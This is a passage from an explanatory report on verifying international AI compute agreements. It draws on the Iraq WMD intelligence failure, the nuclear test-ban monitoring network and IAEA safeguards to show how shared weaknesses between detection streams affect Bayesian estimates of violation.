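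Ignoring the choice of route can also make streams look more independent than they are. Suppose half of all violations happen at known clusters, where each of four streams detects 90% of them, and half at hidden clusters, where no stream detects any. Each stream then misses 55% of violations overall. Multiplying the four miss rates implies that about 9% of violations escape every stream, but the true figure is about 50%, because all four streams miss every violation at the hidden clusters. The verifier should therefore calculate the combined miss rate separately for each route.

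Wasil and colleagues compare a combination of verification methods to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, in which the strengths of one method cover the weaknesses of others. The comparison works if the methods have unrelated weaknesses and a violator has to get past all of them. But a prover will look for weaknesses that the methods share, and a hidden cluster avoids every method that monitors only known sites.

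The methods that could find a hidden cluster also share a weakness in detecting small sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares sites of different sizes. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 can use the same sort of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. Smaller sites' power use is also harder to distinguish from that of ordinary businesses, and fewer employees know about them. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

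Koopmanschap and Barten also reviewed eight proposals for AI agreements and found that they paid less attention to hidden sites. They list 15 kinds of measure for keeping monitored chips under control, 11 for controlling new chips and 8 for finding hidden capacity. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) groups 28 mechanisms by target, including covert projects, declared organisations and declared chips, which makes gaps in coverage easier to spot.

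Chip tracking could narrow the search for hidden sites. If every new chip went to a monitored facility, the verifier would only have to look for chips that existed when the agreement began. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million H100-equivalents to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million untraced, a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. But that is still enough for 100 clusters of 10,000, and they accept that a state could conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

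### Causes that the four streams share

A chip's vendor can affect both attestation and supply-chain records. According to Baker and colleagues, the vendor normally approves the system software that secure boot will accept. Its list of serial numbers would also be a natural starting point for a registry. If a vendor left 10,000 chips off that list, the verifier would not expect attestations from them and would find no gap in the sales records. Because there are so few suppliers, many of the other records come from the same companies.

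At a declared site, attestation reports, power readings and network records might all reach the verifier through the prover's network, where the prover could delay them or an innocent outage could interrupt them all at once. Digital signatures would expose any alteration in transit but could not prevent delays or outages. The verifier would also compare several streams with the same work logs, so an error in the logs could produce several discrepancies at once.

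A government that controls the electricity grid, the customs service and the police could weaken the grid data, the customs records and the insider reports all at once. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that monitoring a region's electricity use requires help from its utilities, and that a state can refuse to let surveillance aircraft fly over its territory. Satellites are an exception because they can pass over a state without its permission.

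Streams can also become linked after the data arrive. A team of analysts that trusts the prover might attribute missing chips to slow deliveries, extra power use to hot weather, and an insider's allegation to a grudge. Each explanation could be reasonable, but the team's trust in the prover has influenced all three.

News from one stream can prompt a report in another. Suppose a newspaper publishes a satellite image of an unexplained building. Two contractors then report that they found the place suspicious, and a customs officer discovers an odd shipment to the same district. These four warnings may not be independent. The contractors may have reinterpreted what they saw after reading the article, and customs officers might have found equally odd shipments to other districts if they had checked.

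### How one source looked like many in Iraq

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies published a joint assessment that Iraq had biological weapons, had resumed making chemical weapons and, in the view of most agencies, was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion found that all three conclusions were wrong. The WMD Commission, a presidential commission, examined the failure in its *Case Study* of Iraq, a chapter of its *Report to the President* (2005).

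The claim about biological weapons depended mainly on an Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball, who described mobile factories for making them. A foreign intelligence service questioned him but refused American requests to question him directly. The US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports of what he had said. The 2002 assessment attributed its conclusion to multiple sources, but the other three had supplied only one report each. The agency had already declared one of those three a fabricator in May 2002, but it did not withdraw his report or attach a warning to it, and analysts were using it again by July.

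Nobody took full responsibility for checking Curveball. The officials who circulated his reports thought this was the analysts' job, but analysts without access to him could judge little more than whether his story was plausible. A second foreign service officially supported his account, but it relied on the same man and had its own doubts.

Believing there was other evidence also made people less careful. In autumn 2002, a foreign official told a CIA division chief that Curveball might be a fabricator. The division chief passed this on but thought it was "no big deal", because he assumed other sources supported the claim. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim to the United Nations Security Council. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, notes that two major official inquiries traced the claim mainly to Curveball.

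Satellite images could have provided an independent check. They showed a wall across the route that the mobile factories supposedly took through one site. Analysts discounted the images, suggesting that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive them. When CIA officers finally questioned Curveball in March 2004, he could not explain the wall, and the agencies withdrew all his reports.

The nuclear evidence had a similar flaw. Three reports that Iraq was buying uranium from Niger came from one foreign service and rested on forged documents. The IAEA recognised the forgeries as soon as it examined them. One document mentioned a meeting on Wednesday, 7 July 2000, but that date was a Friday.

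The assessment that Iraq had chemical weapons relied mainly on satellite images of tanker trucks, but a CIA analyst told the WMD Commission that much of the confidence in it came from confidence in the biological weapons case. Curveball's inventions had therefore strengthened a conclusion about a different kind of weapon. Analysts also thought the trucks had become more active from March 2002, but the commission found that the apparent increase may have been partly due to US satellites taking more pictures of the sites.

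Because Iraq had concealed weapons programmes before 1991, analysts read all of this evidence on the shared assumption that it was still doing so, and they often dismissed contrary evidence as deception. Under an AI agreement, a similar presumption of guilt could make a false accusation look well supported, while a presumption of innocence could lead analysts to overlook a real violation.

### When dependence helps the verifier

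Some links between streams help the verifier, because the steps that defeat one stream can expose the prover to another. Suppose that power monitoring and compute accounting each miss 20% of violations. If their misses are independent, 4% of violations escape both. But suppose that most of the violations power monitoring misses are disguised training runs, and that the disguise takes a lot of extra chip time. If compute accounting then misses only 5% of the violations that power monitoring misses, 1% of all violations escape both. The most effective disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tested required much more computation.

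A prover that generates its own electricity could face a similar tradeoff. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW. Some naval reactors produce that much, so a state might be able to run a large hidden site without using its electricity grid. Grid records would then not show the site's power use, but the prover would need fuel, reactor engineers and guards, so there would be more potential witnesses.

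Small sites can weaken several streams without a similar penalty, unless the prover has to divide a large cluster among many of them, which takes more buildings, network connections and staff. When choosing an additional stream, a verifier should therefore consider how hard that stream would be to evade together with the existing ones, as well as how often it detects violations by itself.

### Tests and remedies

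The most direct test is to trace each item of evidence to its origin. The verifier would record who or what made the observation, which equipment and networks carried it, who interpreted it and what they already knew. Curveball's reports would then count as one source. If a source or instrument later proves unreliable, the verifier should also be able to use the record to find every judgment that relied on it. In 2005, the WMD Commission found that US agencies still had no electronic system for tracking the sources behind their finished reports.

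Separating collection from analysis can prevent some of the links between streams that form after data arrive. The team responsible for each stream could write down its findings before seeing those of other teams, and a different group could combine them. Complete separation would be a mistake, though, because collectors need to tell analysts how they gathered their data. Some of the analysts studying Iraq's tanker trucks did not know that satellites were taking more pictures. Somebody also needs to see everything that a source has reported. Other analysts saw only the reports on their own subject, and failed to notice that one source claimed to know about Iraq's chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes.

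Designers can remove some shared causes. Baker and colleagues suggest it may be possible to transfer the authority to approve chip software from the vendor to a verifier. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a scheme that would reduce the verifier's dependence on the chip vendor and the prover's computers by using purpose-built monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides have verified. But if several streams used that data centre for their analysis, a flaw in it could corrupt them all.

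Verifiers can also plant known test cases. With the prover's permission, inspectors might run undeclared work on some chips or move a few servers without updating the registry, then check which streams detect these staged violations. If two streams each miss 20 of 100 tests and their failures are independent, both should miss the same test about four times. Fifteen joint misses would suggest a shared weakness. Rare failures take many tests to find. If three streams jointly miss 5.8% of violations, as in the earlier example, 50 tests still have about a 5% chance of producing no joint miss.

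Planted tests may also fail to reveal a weakness that the prover is saving for a real violation. Baker et al. and Wasil et al. both recommend red teaming, in which specialists take the prover's side and try to defeat the system. A red team could test independence by looking for one action that defeats several streams, such as removing chips from a vendor's list of serial numbers. Even a good red team may miss something that a state with more time and money would find, so a verifier should be wary of any calculation that puts the joint miss rate as low as 0.8%.

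## How the nuclear test-ban monitors combine their signals

The International Monitoring System, a worldwide network for detecting nuclear explosions, has combined signals from several sources into single findings for more than 20 years. It is the most developed working example of this method, which is called fusion.

The network exists to verify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. The treaty opened for signature in 1996 and has 187 signatories, but it cannot take effect until nine more of the 44 states listed in an annex ratify it. A preparatory body in Vienna, usually called the CTBTO, already runs the network provisionally. As of February 2026, 307 of the 337 planned facilities were certified (CTBTO, 2026). The breakdown below comes from CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

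| Type of facility | Certified | Planned | What it senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 45 | 50 | Ground vibrations, reported continuously |
| Auxiliary seismic | 110 | 120 | Ground vibrations, reported on request |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 | Sound in the ocean |
| Infrasound | 54 | 60 | Sound in the air too low for people to hear |
| Radionuclide | 73 | 80 | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases |
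| Radionuclide laboratory | 14 | 16 | Radioactivity in samples from the stations |

### What each kind of station adds

Many primary seismic stations are arrays, groups of sensors spread over as much as 60 kilometres. A passing wave reaches each sensor at a slightly different time, which shows the direction it came from. Combining their recordings also makes weak signals easier to separate from noise. In theory, a 16-sensor array can detect a signal a quarter as strong as the weakest one a single sensor could detect.

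Eleven hydroacoustic stations are enough to monitor the world's oceans because one layer of seawater carries sound for thousands of kilometres. Six use underwater microphones, and the other five use cheaper but less effective seismometers on steep-sided islands. Infrasound stations measure tiny changes in air pressure. Radionuclide stations draw air through a filter and measure the radioactivity of what it catches, and 40 of them will also have systems that test for radioactive gases. By the end of 2025, 26 of those systems had passed certification.

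An explosion in the air would produce strong infrasound and a lot of radioactive material, and one under water would produce clear hydroacoustic signals. Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues (2012), in *CTBTO*, a manual chapter by staff at the organisation's data centre, therefore expect a secret test to be underground, as every nuclear explosion since 1980 had been. To detect an underground test, the verifier depends mainly on the seismic stations and on whatever gas escapes. The other stations are still useful because they deter tests in the air or under water, which would be easier to carry out.

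### From a vibration to an event

Signals from all the stations go to the International Data Centre in Vienna. For each seismic station, a computer first picks out possible arrivals, the moments when a wave reaches the sensors. It compares the average strength of the signal over about one second with the average over about a minute. If the ratio of the short average to the long one exceeds a threshold, often between 3.5 and 6, the computer records an arrival, with its time, strength and direction.

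Most of these arrivals are false, because wind, traffic and faulty equipment can all produce signals that exceed the threshold. *NET-VISA* (Arora, Russell and Sudderth, 2013) puts the false share as high as 90%. The data centre tolerates so many because the next step, association, removes most of them.

Association means finding arrivals at different stations that came from the same event. Seismologists know roughly how fast waves travel through the Earth, so they can predict when waves from an event at a given place and time should reach each station. The data centre's rules allow an error of about two seconds either way. Suppose each station records one false arrival every ten minutes. The chance that a given station has one in the right four-second window is about 1 in 150, and the chance that two given stations both do is about 1 in 22,500. However, the association program tries so many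 combinations of stations, places and times that some false events still get through.

The data centre limits these with event-definition criteria, a points system for deciding which events to list. The first wave to reach a primary array scores 1.0 point for its time, 0.4 for its direction and 0.4 for its slowness, a measure of how fast it crossed the array. At a primary station without an array, direction and slowness score only 0.2 each. An event needs 3.55 points to appear in the automatic lists and 4.6 to appear in the final bulletin.

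| Stations that record the first wave | Points | Automatic list | Final bulletin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One array, one single station | 3.2 | No | No |
| Two arrays | 3.6 | Yes | No |
| Three single stations | 4.2 | Yes | No |
| One array, two single stations | 4.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Three arrays | 5.4 | Yes | Yes |

Later waves from the same event can add points. Data from auxiliary stations add none, but they help to locate the event. The computer produces three automatic lists, the last about six hours after the signals arrive. Once it has a rough location from the primary stations, the computer requests data from auxiliary stations within about 3,300 kilometres and uses them to improve the later lists.

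Analysts then review the last automatic list, correcting errors, deleting false events and looking for missing ones. Arora and colleagues estimated that about half of the automatic events were spurious and that the list missed nearly a third of the real events in the relevant size range. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, estimates that about 60% of events in the final bulletin began on the automatic list. Analysts added the rest from other searches, some of which they did from scratch. The data centre aims to publish the bulletin within ten days until the treaty enters into force, when the target would become 48 hours.

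Even after this review, some events that analysts consider real do not score enough points for the official bulletin. *Influence of Event Definition Criteria (EDC) on IDC SHI products* (2025) reports that their share has grown from 4.5% to about 26.5%. Lowering the required score would let in more small events, but also more mistakes. Kitov describes experiments that searched for signals resembling those of past events. Analysts who checked the results confirmed 50% to 70% more events than the bulletin contained, all of which met the existing criteria. The bulletin therefore misses events because of the search method as well as the criteria.

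### Screening out earthquakes

Almost everything in the bulletin is an earthquake, so the data centre screens out events that look natural. Its most effective test compares an event's size measured from waves that travel through the Earth's interior (mb) with its size measured from waves that travel along the surface (Ms). An explosion is small and sudden, while an earthquake involves a longer slip along a fault and produces stronger surface waves. An explosion therefore usually has a smaller Ms than an earthquake with the same mb.

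The event's depth is another test, because nobody can place a bomb tens of kilometres underground. The data centre also considers whether the event happened offshore and how waves normally behave in that region.

An event that remains after screening is not necessarily suspicious. Its surface waves may have been too weak to measure, or it may have been a mine blast. Screening leaves states with fewer events to examine, but they still have to work out what those events were.

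### Waves show where, gas shows what

To locate an event, the computer starts with a guess, calculates when the waves should have reached each station, and adjusts the place, depth and time until the predictions fit the arrivals as closely as possible. It also calculates an ellipse on the map that has a 90% chance of containing the true location.

The strength of the waves gives the event's magnitude. Converting this into explosive power is harder, because the same bomb shakes the ground more in hard rock than in loose, dry soil. Negotiators designed the network around an explosion equivalent to 1,000 tonnes of TNT. According to the CTBTO, the network can now identify events consistent with a nuclear test of about 500 tonnes or more.

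Waves can show that an explosion happened, but enough ordinary explosives would produce similar waves. Proof that it was nuclear comes from fission products, the radioactive atoms left when uranium or plutonium splits. Rock traps most of them after an underground test. Xenon is the most useful exception because it is a gas that hardly reacts with anything and can seep out through cracks.

When a station detects radioactive xenon, analysts use wind records to calculate where the air could have come from. This usually gives a broad region, much less precise than a seismic location. They then check whether a suspicious seismic event happened in that region at a time that fits the detection. Nuclear reactors and factories that make medical isotopes also release xenon, so some is always present in the air. To learn what levels are normal, the CTBTO has been running three transportable gas detectors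 in Japan.

The data centre therefore combines the two streams in two stages. It merges seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound arrivals early, because each has a time and often a direction. It analyses radioactivity separately, then uses a weather model to link it to an event.

### The North Korean tests

North Korea has announced six nuclear tests, all underground, in 2006, 2009, 2013, 2016 (two tests) and 2017. The network's seismic stations detected all six, but the gas evidence was much less complete.

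The test of 9 October 2006 was small, with a magnitude of about 4.1. Around two weeks later, a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada detected xenon-133, and weather models showed that the gas could have come from North Korea. The test of 25 May 2009 was larger, and many more seismic stations recorded it, but no station found radioactive gas that could be linked to it.

Few governments doubted that the 2009 explosion was nuclear. North Korea had announced it, the seismic waves came from the same area as in 2006, and it would have been hard to bring in thousands of tonnes of ordinary explosives unnoticed. But the network detected no radioactive gas, which would have been physical proof, probably because the rock had sealed it in.

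Proof of the nuclear test of 12 February 2013 came only 55 days later, when a station at Takasaki in Japan detected two radioactive forms of xenon. Xenon-133 loses half its radioactivity about every five days and xenon-131m about every 12, so the ratio between them changes as the gas ages. The ratio at Takasaki suggested that fission had occurred more than 50 days earlier, which fitted the date of the test. By the time of the detection, less than a thousandth of the original xenon-133 would have remained.

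Finding the right gas is therefore strong evidence of a nuclear test, while finding none is only weak evidence against one. If half of all underground tests leaked enough gas to detect, for example, finding none would only halve the odds that an explosion was nuclear.

A violator could try to weaken both the seismic and the radioactive signals. Setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity muffles the seismic waves, and Kitov writes that a cavity with a radius of about 20 metres might hide an explosion of around 1,000 tonnes. In hard rock, radioactive material could still escape through cracks and expose the test. A thick layer of salt could contain it, so a site with such a layer could hide the test from both the seismometers and the gas detectors. Kitov suggests using more sensitive methods to search areas with these deposits.

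### NET-VISA and the value of missing signals

The association program that produced the automatic lists dates from the 1990s and follows many hand-written rules. In 2009, Arora and colleagues began a replacement, NET-VISA, that uses Bayesian probability. For any possible set of events, it calculates

P(events | arrivals) ∝ P(events) × P(arrivals | events)

where the symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". P(events) is how probable those events were before anyone looked at the signals. It depends mostly on where past earthquakes happened, but the model also gives every point on Earth a small probability, since a nuclear test could take place anywhere. P(arrivals | events) is how probable the recorded arrivals would be if those events had happened. It takes account of each station's sensitivity, its usual errors and how many false arrivals it produces. The program looks for the set of events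 that makes the product largest.

This lets NET-VISA treat a missing signal as evidence. Suppose a station would detect a given event 90% of the time but recorded nothing. That result is about ten times as probable if the event never happened as if it did. The older program ignored stations that detected nothing.

NET-VISA can also accept an unusual combination of signals that a fixed rule would reject. For one event north of New Zealand, a station recorded a slower type of wave, but the computer missed the faster one that should have come first. The older program required the faster wave, so it used an arrival from a different station and put the event more than 600 kilometres from where analysts later placed it. NET-VISA accepted the slower wave without the faster one and came within about 250 kilometres of the analysts' location. The analysts eventually found the missed wave by hand.

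Arora and colleagues trained the model on two and a half months of data and tested it on seven other days, using the analysts' list as the correct answer.

| Events on the analysts' list | Older program found | NET-VISA found |
|---|---|---|
| All 832 | 69.7% | 88.5% |
| Magnitude 3 to 4 | 66.5% | 88.0% |
| Magnitude above 4 | 86.6% | 92.1% |
| Detecting stations on all sides | 100% | 100% |
| Detecting stations all in one quarter of the compass | 48.8% | 77.0% |

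NET-VISA missed about 60% fewer events than the older program without reporting more false ones. It helped most when there was little evidence. It had a slight advantage in the test because, unlike the older program, it could use auxiliary stations to propose an event.

The analysts' list was also incomplete. Arora and colleagues compared both lists with a catalogue of 132 events from a denser network in the United States. The analysts had found four of those events and NET-VISA had found 19, so some of NET-VISA's apparent false alarms were real events.

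After NET-VISA had run at the data centre, Arora reported that it cut missed events by a factor of two to three at the same rate of false events. A separate assessment, *Evaluation and comparison of the results of the NET-VISA seismic event association*, also found it better overall, though it missed some events that the older program caught. In 2018, analysts began using its output as a second list, to check after they had reviewed the first. In 2025, 16 years after the project began, a technical working group of the member states approved it as the new starting point for the analysts' review.

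### Who decides what an event was

The data centre collects and analyses the data but does not rule on whether a state has broken the treaty. It gives the data and its bulletins to the member states, which make their own assessments and can also use other information. *Putting the CTBT into practice* notes that the treaty allows states to submit evidence from their own satellites and sensors, and that many countries have extensive seismic networks.

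According to CTBTO, the organisation cannot formally bring a possible explosion to the United Nations' attention until the treaty takes effect. Until then, no one can demand an on-site inspection under the treaty either. Member states can already use the organisation's data to ask the Security Council to act.

This arrangement protects the technical staff from pressure to accuse or clear a particular government. They can also say the evidence is inconclusive, as they did about two tiny seismic events near China's Lop Nur test site in June 2020. But two states can draw opposite conclusions from the same data, and a state without seismologists may have to rely on an ally's opinion. The CTBTO has tried to reduce that dependence by training analysts and supplying equipment. Since 2022, seventeen states have set up or revived national centres for analysing the data.

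### How far the comparison with AI goes

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) concludes that verifying an AI treaty could become as manageable as verifying nuclear arms control, with substantial preparation. He finds no known major failure in the strongest monitoring system for each of three kinds of nuclear treaty. But the test-ban network has some advantages that the four AI streams lack.

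Association works so well for explosions because each one happens at one moment in one place. Training a large model takes months, possibly at several sites. An unrelated seismic arrival is unlikely to fall in the right four-second window by chance, whereas an unrelated customs discrepancy has a 25% chance of falling in any given quarter of the year. An AI verifier would need to match quantities as well. For instance, if 10,000 chips were missing and an unexplained building drew 15 MW, the two figures would match at the Colossus ratio of power to chips. The match would still be loose, because estimates of both chips and power can be wrong by tens of percent.

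The length of a violation also helps the AI verifier. An explosion's waves pass a station once, and if the station's sensors are not working at that moment, the station misses them. During a training run, a power meter can collect months of readings, and an engineer has months to decide whether to report the run.

**Control of the equipment.** Test-ban sensors measure waves and gases that the prover cannot recall once they leave its territory. But many stations stand on the territory of states that might break the treaty, so each station signs its data with a private key in a tamper-resistant device, and seismic stations report whether anyone has opened the vault or borehole that holds the sensors. If a state falsified one station's data anyway, stations in other countries would probably have recorded the same waves.

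Satellites can give an AI verifier a similar outside view, but the verifier's other technical evidence comes from equipment or records that the prover may control. Baker expects that inspectors would have to visit data centres to confirm that the chips' monitoring features were present and intact.

Arora and colleagues assume in their model that about 4.6 seismic events occur an hour, or roughly 40,000 a year. Almost none is an explosion, but each one tests the sensors, software and analysts. An AI verifier could learn from compliant data centres how often its methods raise false alarms, but it would have to rely mainly on staged violations to estimate how often they detect cheating.

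Any state that has signed the test-ban treaty can obtain the network's data and repeat the analysis. That makes it practical to leave the judgment to states, since a government that doubts the bulletin can have its own experts check it. Records from an AI data centre, however, could reveal trade secrets, customers' data or military work, so many states might see only a summary of the evidence and would have to decide whether to trust the people who had examined the rest.

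## How to weigh several streams in one judgment

Governments that see only a summary of the evidence will want to know how the verifier reached its conclusion. NET-VISA, the test-ban network's program for finding seismic events, uses Bayesian probability. A verifier can likewise use Bayes' rule to combine a few flags about one suspected cluster, and anyone can check the result with a pocket calculator.

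### Bayes' rule

Odds are another way of writing a probability. If the probability of a violation is 2%, the odds are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again.

Let V stand for a violation, C for compliance and E for a piece of evidence. The probability that V and E are both true equals P(E) × P(V | E), and it also equals P(V) × P(E | V). Setting the two equal and dividing by P(E) gives

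P(V | E) = P(V) × P(E | V) ÷ P(E)

The same steps for compliance give

P(C | E) = P(C) × P(E | C) ÷ P(E)

Dividing the upper equation by the lower one cancels P(E), which would be hard to estimate:

P(V | E) ÷ P(C | E) = [P(V) ÷ P(C)] × [P(E | V) ÷ P(E | C)]

The left-hand side is the posterior odds, meaning the odds once the verifier has seen the evidence. On the right are the prior odds, from before the evidence arrived, and the likelihood ratio. So

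posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

When more evidence arrives, the verifier multiplies its current odds by the new likelihood ratio. If the streams are independent in the sense defined earlier, it can use each stream's ordinary likelihood ratio, in any order. If they are linked, each ratio has to allow for the evidence already counted.

### A worked case

Suppose the verifier suspects that a state is running a hidden cluster of about 10,000 chips. Supply-chain records show a batch of chips missing, and a thermal satellite image shows a building that is warm for no known reason. Attestation reports from the declared sites are all in order. Nobody has consulted insiders yet. All the rates below are invented.

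| Stream | Chance of a flag under violation | Chance of a flag under compliance | Likelihood ratio if it flags | Likelihood ratio if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain records | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 | 0.44 |
| Power and heat | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5 | 0.56 |
| Insider reports | 0.30 | 0.02 | 15 | 0.71 |
| Attestation | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.95 |

The last column compares the chances of no flag. For insiders, that is 0.70 ÷ 0.98, or 0.71.

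With a prior of 2%, the posterior odds are (1 ÷ 49) × 6 × 5 × 0.95 = 0.58, or a probability of about 37%. The calculation is easier to follow if we start with 10,000 cases like this one, 200 of them violations, and at each step keep only the cases that match the evidence.

| Evidence so far | Violations left | Compliant cases left | Probability of violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
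| Records flag | 120 | 980 | 11% |
| Heat also flags | 60 | 98 | 38% |
| Attestation is clean | 54 | 93 | 37% |
| Then insiders are silent | 38 | 91 | 29% |
| Or an insider makes a credible report | 16 | 2 | 90% |

Two flags have raised the probability of a violation from 2% to 37%, but an innocent explanation is still more likely because compliant cases were far more common to begin with.

Insiders whom nobody has consulted have a likelihood ratio of 1, so they do not change the probability. If the verifier wrongly treated them as having stayed silent, it would put the probability at 29%.

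The verifier can also work out beforehand how a round of interviews is likely to change the probability. About 18 of the 147 remaining cases would produce a report, so the probability has a 12% chance of rising to 90% and an 88% chance of falling to 29%.

Now suppose an insider does come forward, but after reading about the warm building in a newspaper. After an article like that, people in a compliant state might also report suspicions, perhaps 10% of the time instead of 2%. The likelihood ratio falls from 15 to 3, and the probability is 64% instead of 90%. If the report only repeats the article, its ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 37%.

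### Why clean attestation says little about hidden chips

Attestation moved the probability by only one percentage point. A hidden cluster's chips send the verifier no reports, so attestation could flag this violation only indirectly, for example if the prover had taken some of the chips from a declared site. The declared chips would send clean reports 90% of the time if there were a hidden cluster and 95% of the time if there were none.

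The same reports would matter much more if the two flags concerned a known cluster. Suppose attestation flags 90% of violations there. Clean reports would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.10 ÷ 0.95, or 0.105, and would cut the probability of a violation from 38% to 6%.

A verifier should calculate the probability separately for each way of cheating, as it does the combined miss rate. Suppose the 2% prior consists of 1% for a hidden cluster and 1% for secret use of a known one. If the only evidence is clean attestation, the total falls to about 1.1%, nearly all of it from the possibility of a hidden cluster. A verifier that reported only the total could suggest that attestation had made every kind of violation less likely.

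### State evaluation at the IAEA

For decades, the IAEA has combined different kinds of evidence about states without reducing them to one probability, in a process it calls State evaluation. In 2024 the agency applied safeguards in 190 states, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

The IAEA uses three kinds of information, according to its *Information collection and evaluation*: what the state reports, what the agency learns from its inspections and analysis, and other material such as scientific papers, satellite images and tips from other governments. The tips are a very small part of the total. The accounting reports alone contain around 700,000 entries a year, according to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014).

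The same document describes how judgments are made. For each state, an evaluation group of specialists, led by an officer responsible for that country, compares every item with the others and looks for inconsistencies, such as buildings in a satellite photograph that are missing from the state's site map. Staff also look for innocent errors. If particles from an inspection do not fit the declared activities, they check for a mislabelled sample, a laboratory mistake or contamination, and then take the matter up with the state. The group writes a report, which a division director approves and a committee reviews before recommending a conclusion to the Director General.

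The agency's standard wording for its conclusions can separate declared from undeclared activity. For a state with the fullest type of agreement, the agency may conclude that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". If it found no diversion but is still evaluating whether the state has undeclared material, it limits this conclusion to the declared material. In the worked case, a verifier using this approach could confirm that the declared chips were in permitted use and leave open whether there were hidden chips.

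In 2014 the IAEA planned inspections at declared sites around detection probabilities of 90%, 50% or 20%, depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection. For undeclared activity, it described the required effort only in "more general terms". A hidden cluster is the AI equivalent of undeclared activity, so the IAEA has no ready-made figures for that case.

The agency does have something like a prior. Cooley and Moran, in *Assessment and Use of State-Specific Factors in the Implementation of Safeguards*, describe six factors that can affect how the agency plans safeguards in a state and evaluates the results. They include the type of agreement in force, the state's nuclear industry, and its cooperation with the agency. All six concern law, technology or the state's record under safeguards. The verifier of an AI agreement could base its prior on similar facts, which are easier to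 defend than an opinion about a government's character.

State evaluation works well for evidence that nobody can assign a rate to, such as an odd purchase or an unexpected research paper. Because the agency reviews every state regularly, it can also raise a small inconsistency without implying an accusation.

The main drawback is that outsiders cannot repeat the reasoning. The strongest conclusion requires "sufficiently high confidence", as NTI, a nuclear security non-profit, puts it, and two officials could interpret that phrase quite differently. When the IAEA extended the approach, some member states objected. VCDNP's *Lexical History of the State level Concept* (2020) describes the dispute, which included challenges to the agency's objectivity.

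Publishing performance figures might have helped, but the agency seems to have published fewer of them. In 2014 it said it would keep reporting performance results every year, but FDD (2017), a Washington think tank, complained that the report for 2015 gave no information on whether inspections had met their goals.

### Applying State evaluation to AI

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses in State evaluation. The paper rates them by technical difficulty, the cooperation they need, political support and the time they would take.

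The most practical candidate is a database of public information. The IAEA has one that searches the web twice a day for nuclear news, papers and announcements. Software tags each item by country and facility and ranks its likely relevance, then an analyst confirms or discards it. Independent researchers could build a similar one for AI without any government's permission. Krawec gives voluntary company disclosures a medium rating and compulsory hardware inventories a low one, because the inventories need a central body with the power to demand them.

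Krawec attributes much of the IAEA's success to comparing data across its three kinds of information, and recommends that AI verification also use overlapping sources: public information, voluntary disclosures, and outside checks such as inspections. This is sensible advice about what to collect, but it doesn't settle how much agreement between sources should raise the verifier's confidence, or what to conclude when they conflict. An analyst might also count a company's announcement twice, since it could appear in both the public information and the company's disclosures.

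### Comparing competing explanations

Another approach is to list every plausible explanation and ask how well each fits each piece of evidence. Intelligence analysts call this the analysis of competing hypotheses. Here is how it might look in the worked case, using two pieces of evidence the verifier could still collect.

| Evidence | Hidden cluster | Late deliveries, and a cryptocurrency mine | Chips stolen and resold abroad, and a cryptocurrency mine |
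|---|---|---|---|
| Chips missing from the records | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Unexplained warm building | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Clean attestation at declared sites | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Chips still missing after a year | Expected | Surprising | Expected |
| Power that never pauses in step | Surprising, unless disguised | Expected | Expected |

The three pieces of evidence already collected fit all three explanations, so listing them as support for a hidden cluster would look impressive but would not distinguish it from the alternatives. The last two rows are more useful because they show the verifier what to look for next.

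The list of innocent explanations could be much longer. Koopmanschap and Barten note that telephone exchanges, smelters, paper mills and large refrigerated buildings can also draw steady power day and night, and they cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. Readings from other sensors can be ambiguous too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that some methods of detecting underground construction may not distinguish a data centre from other underground structures.

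This method would have helped in assessing Iraq, because analysts often read ambiguous evidence on the assumption that it was hiding weapons. The method requires people to write down the innocent explanations before they dismiss them. Diplomats can also follow the table without mathematics.

But the table doesn't record how common each explanation is. A warm building may be equally consistent with a cryptocurrency mine and a hidden cluster, even if mines are a hundred times as common. Analysts may also count the cells in each column, which gives five repetitions of one rumour five times the weight of a single good measurement. The table may also leave out the real explanation.

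The verifier can fix the first two faults by replacing "expected" and "surprising" with probabilities and applying Bayes' rule. The list of explanations also helps the verifier estimate the rates. "Compliance" covers late deliveries, thefts, mines and uneventful months, and the 10% chance of a heat flag under compliance is an average over all of them.

### Fixed rules

The simplest method is to count flags. The parties could agree, for example, that any two out of four make a case suspicious. The test-ban data centre already uses a more refined rule of this kind, its points system, to decide which seismic events to list.

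A fixed rule is quick to apply, and neither side can change it to suit itself once a case has begun. It also lets the parties settle the hardest arguments before they know which side the answer will hurt. Daley's reference case similarly has both states agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach. A rule's total number of false alarms is also easy to calculate from each stream's false-alarm rate.

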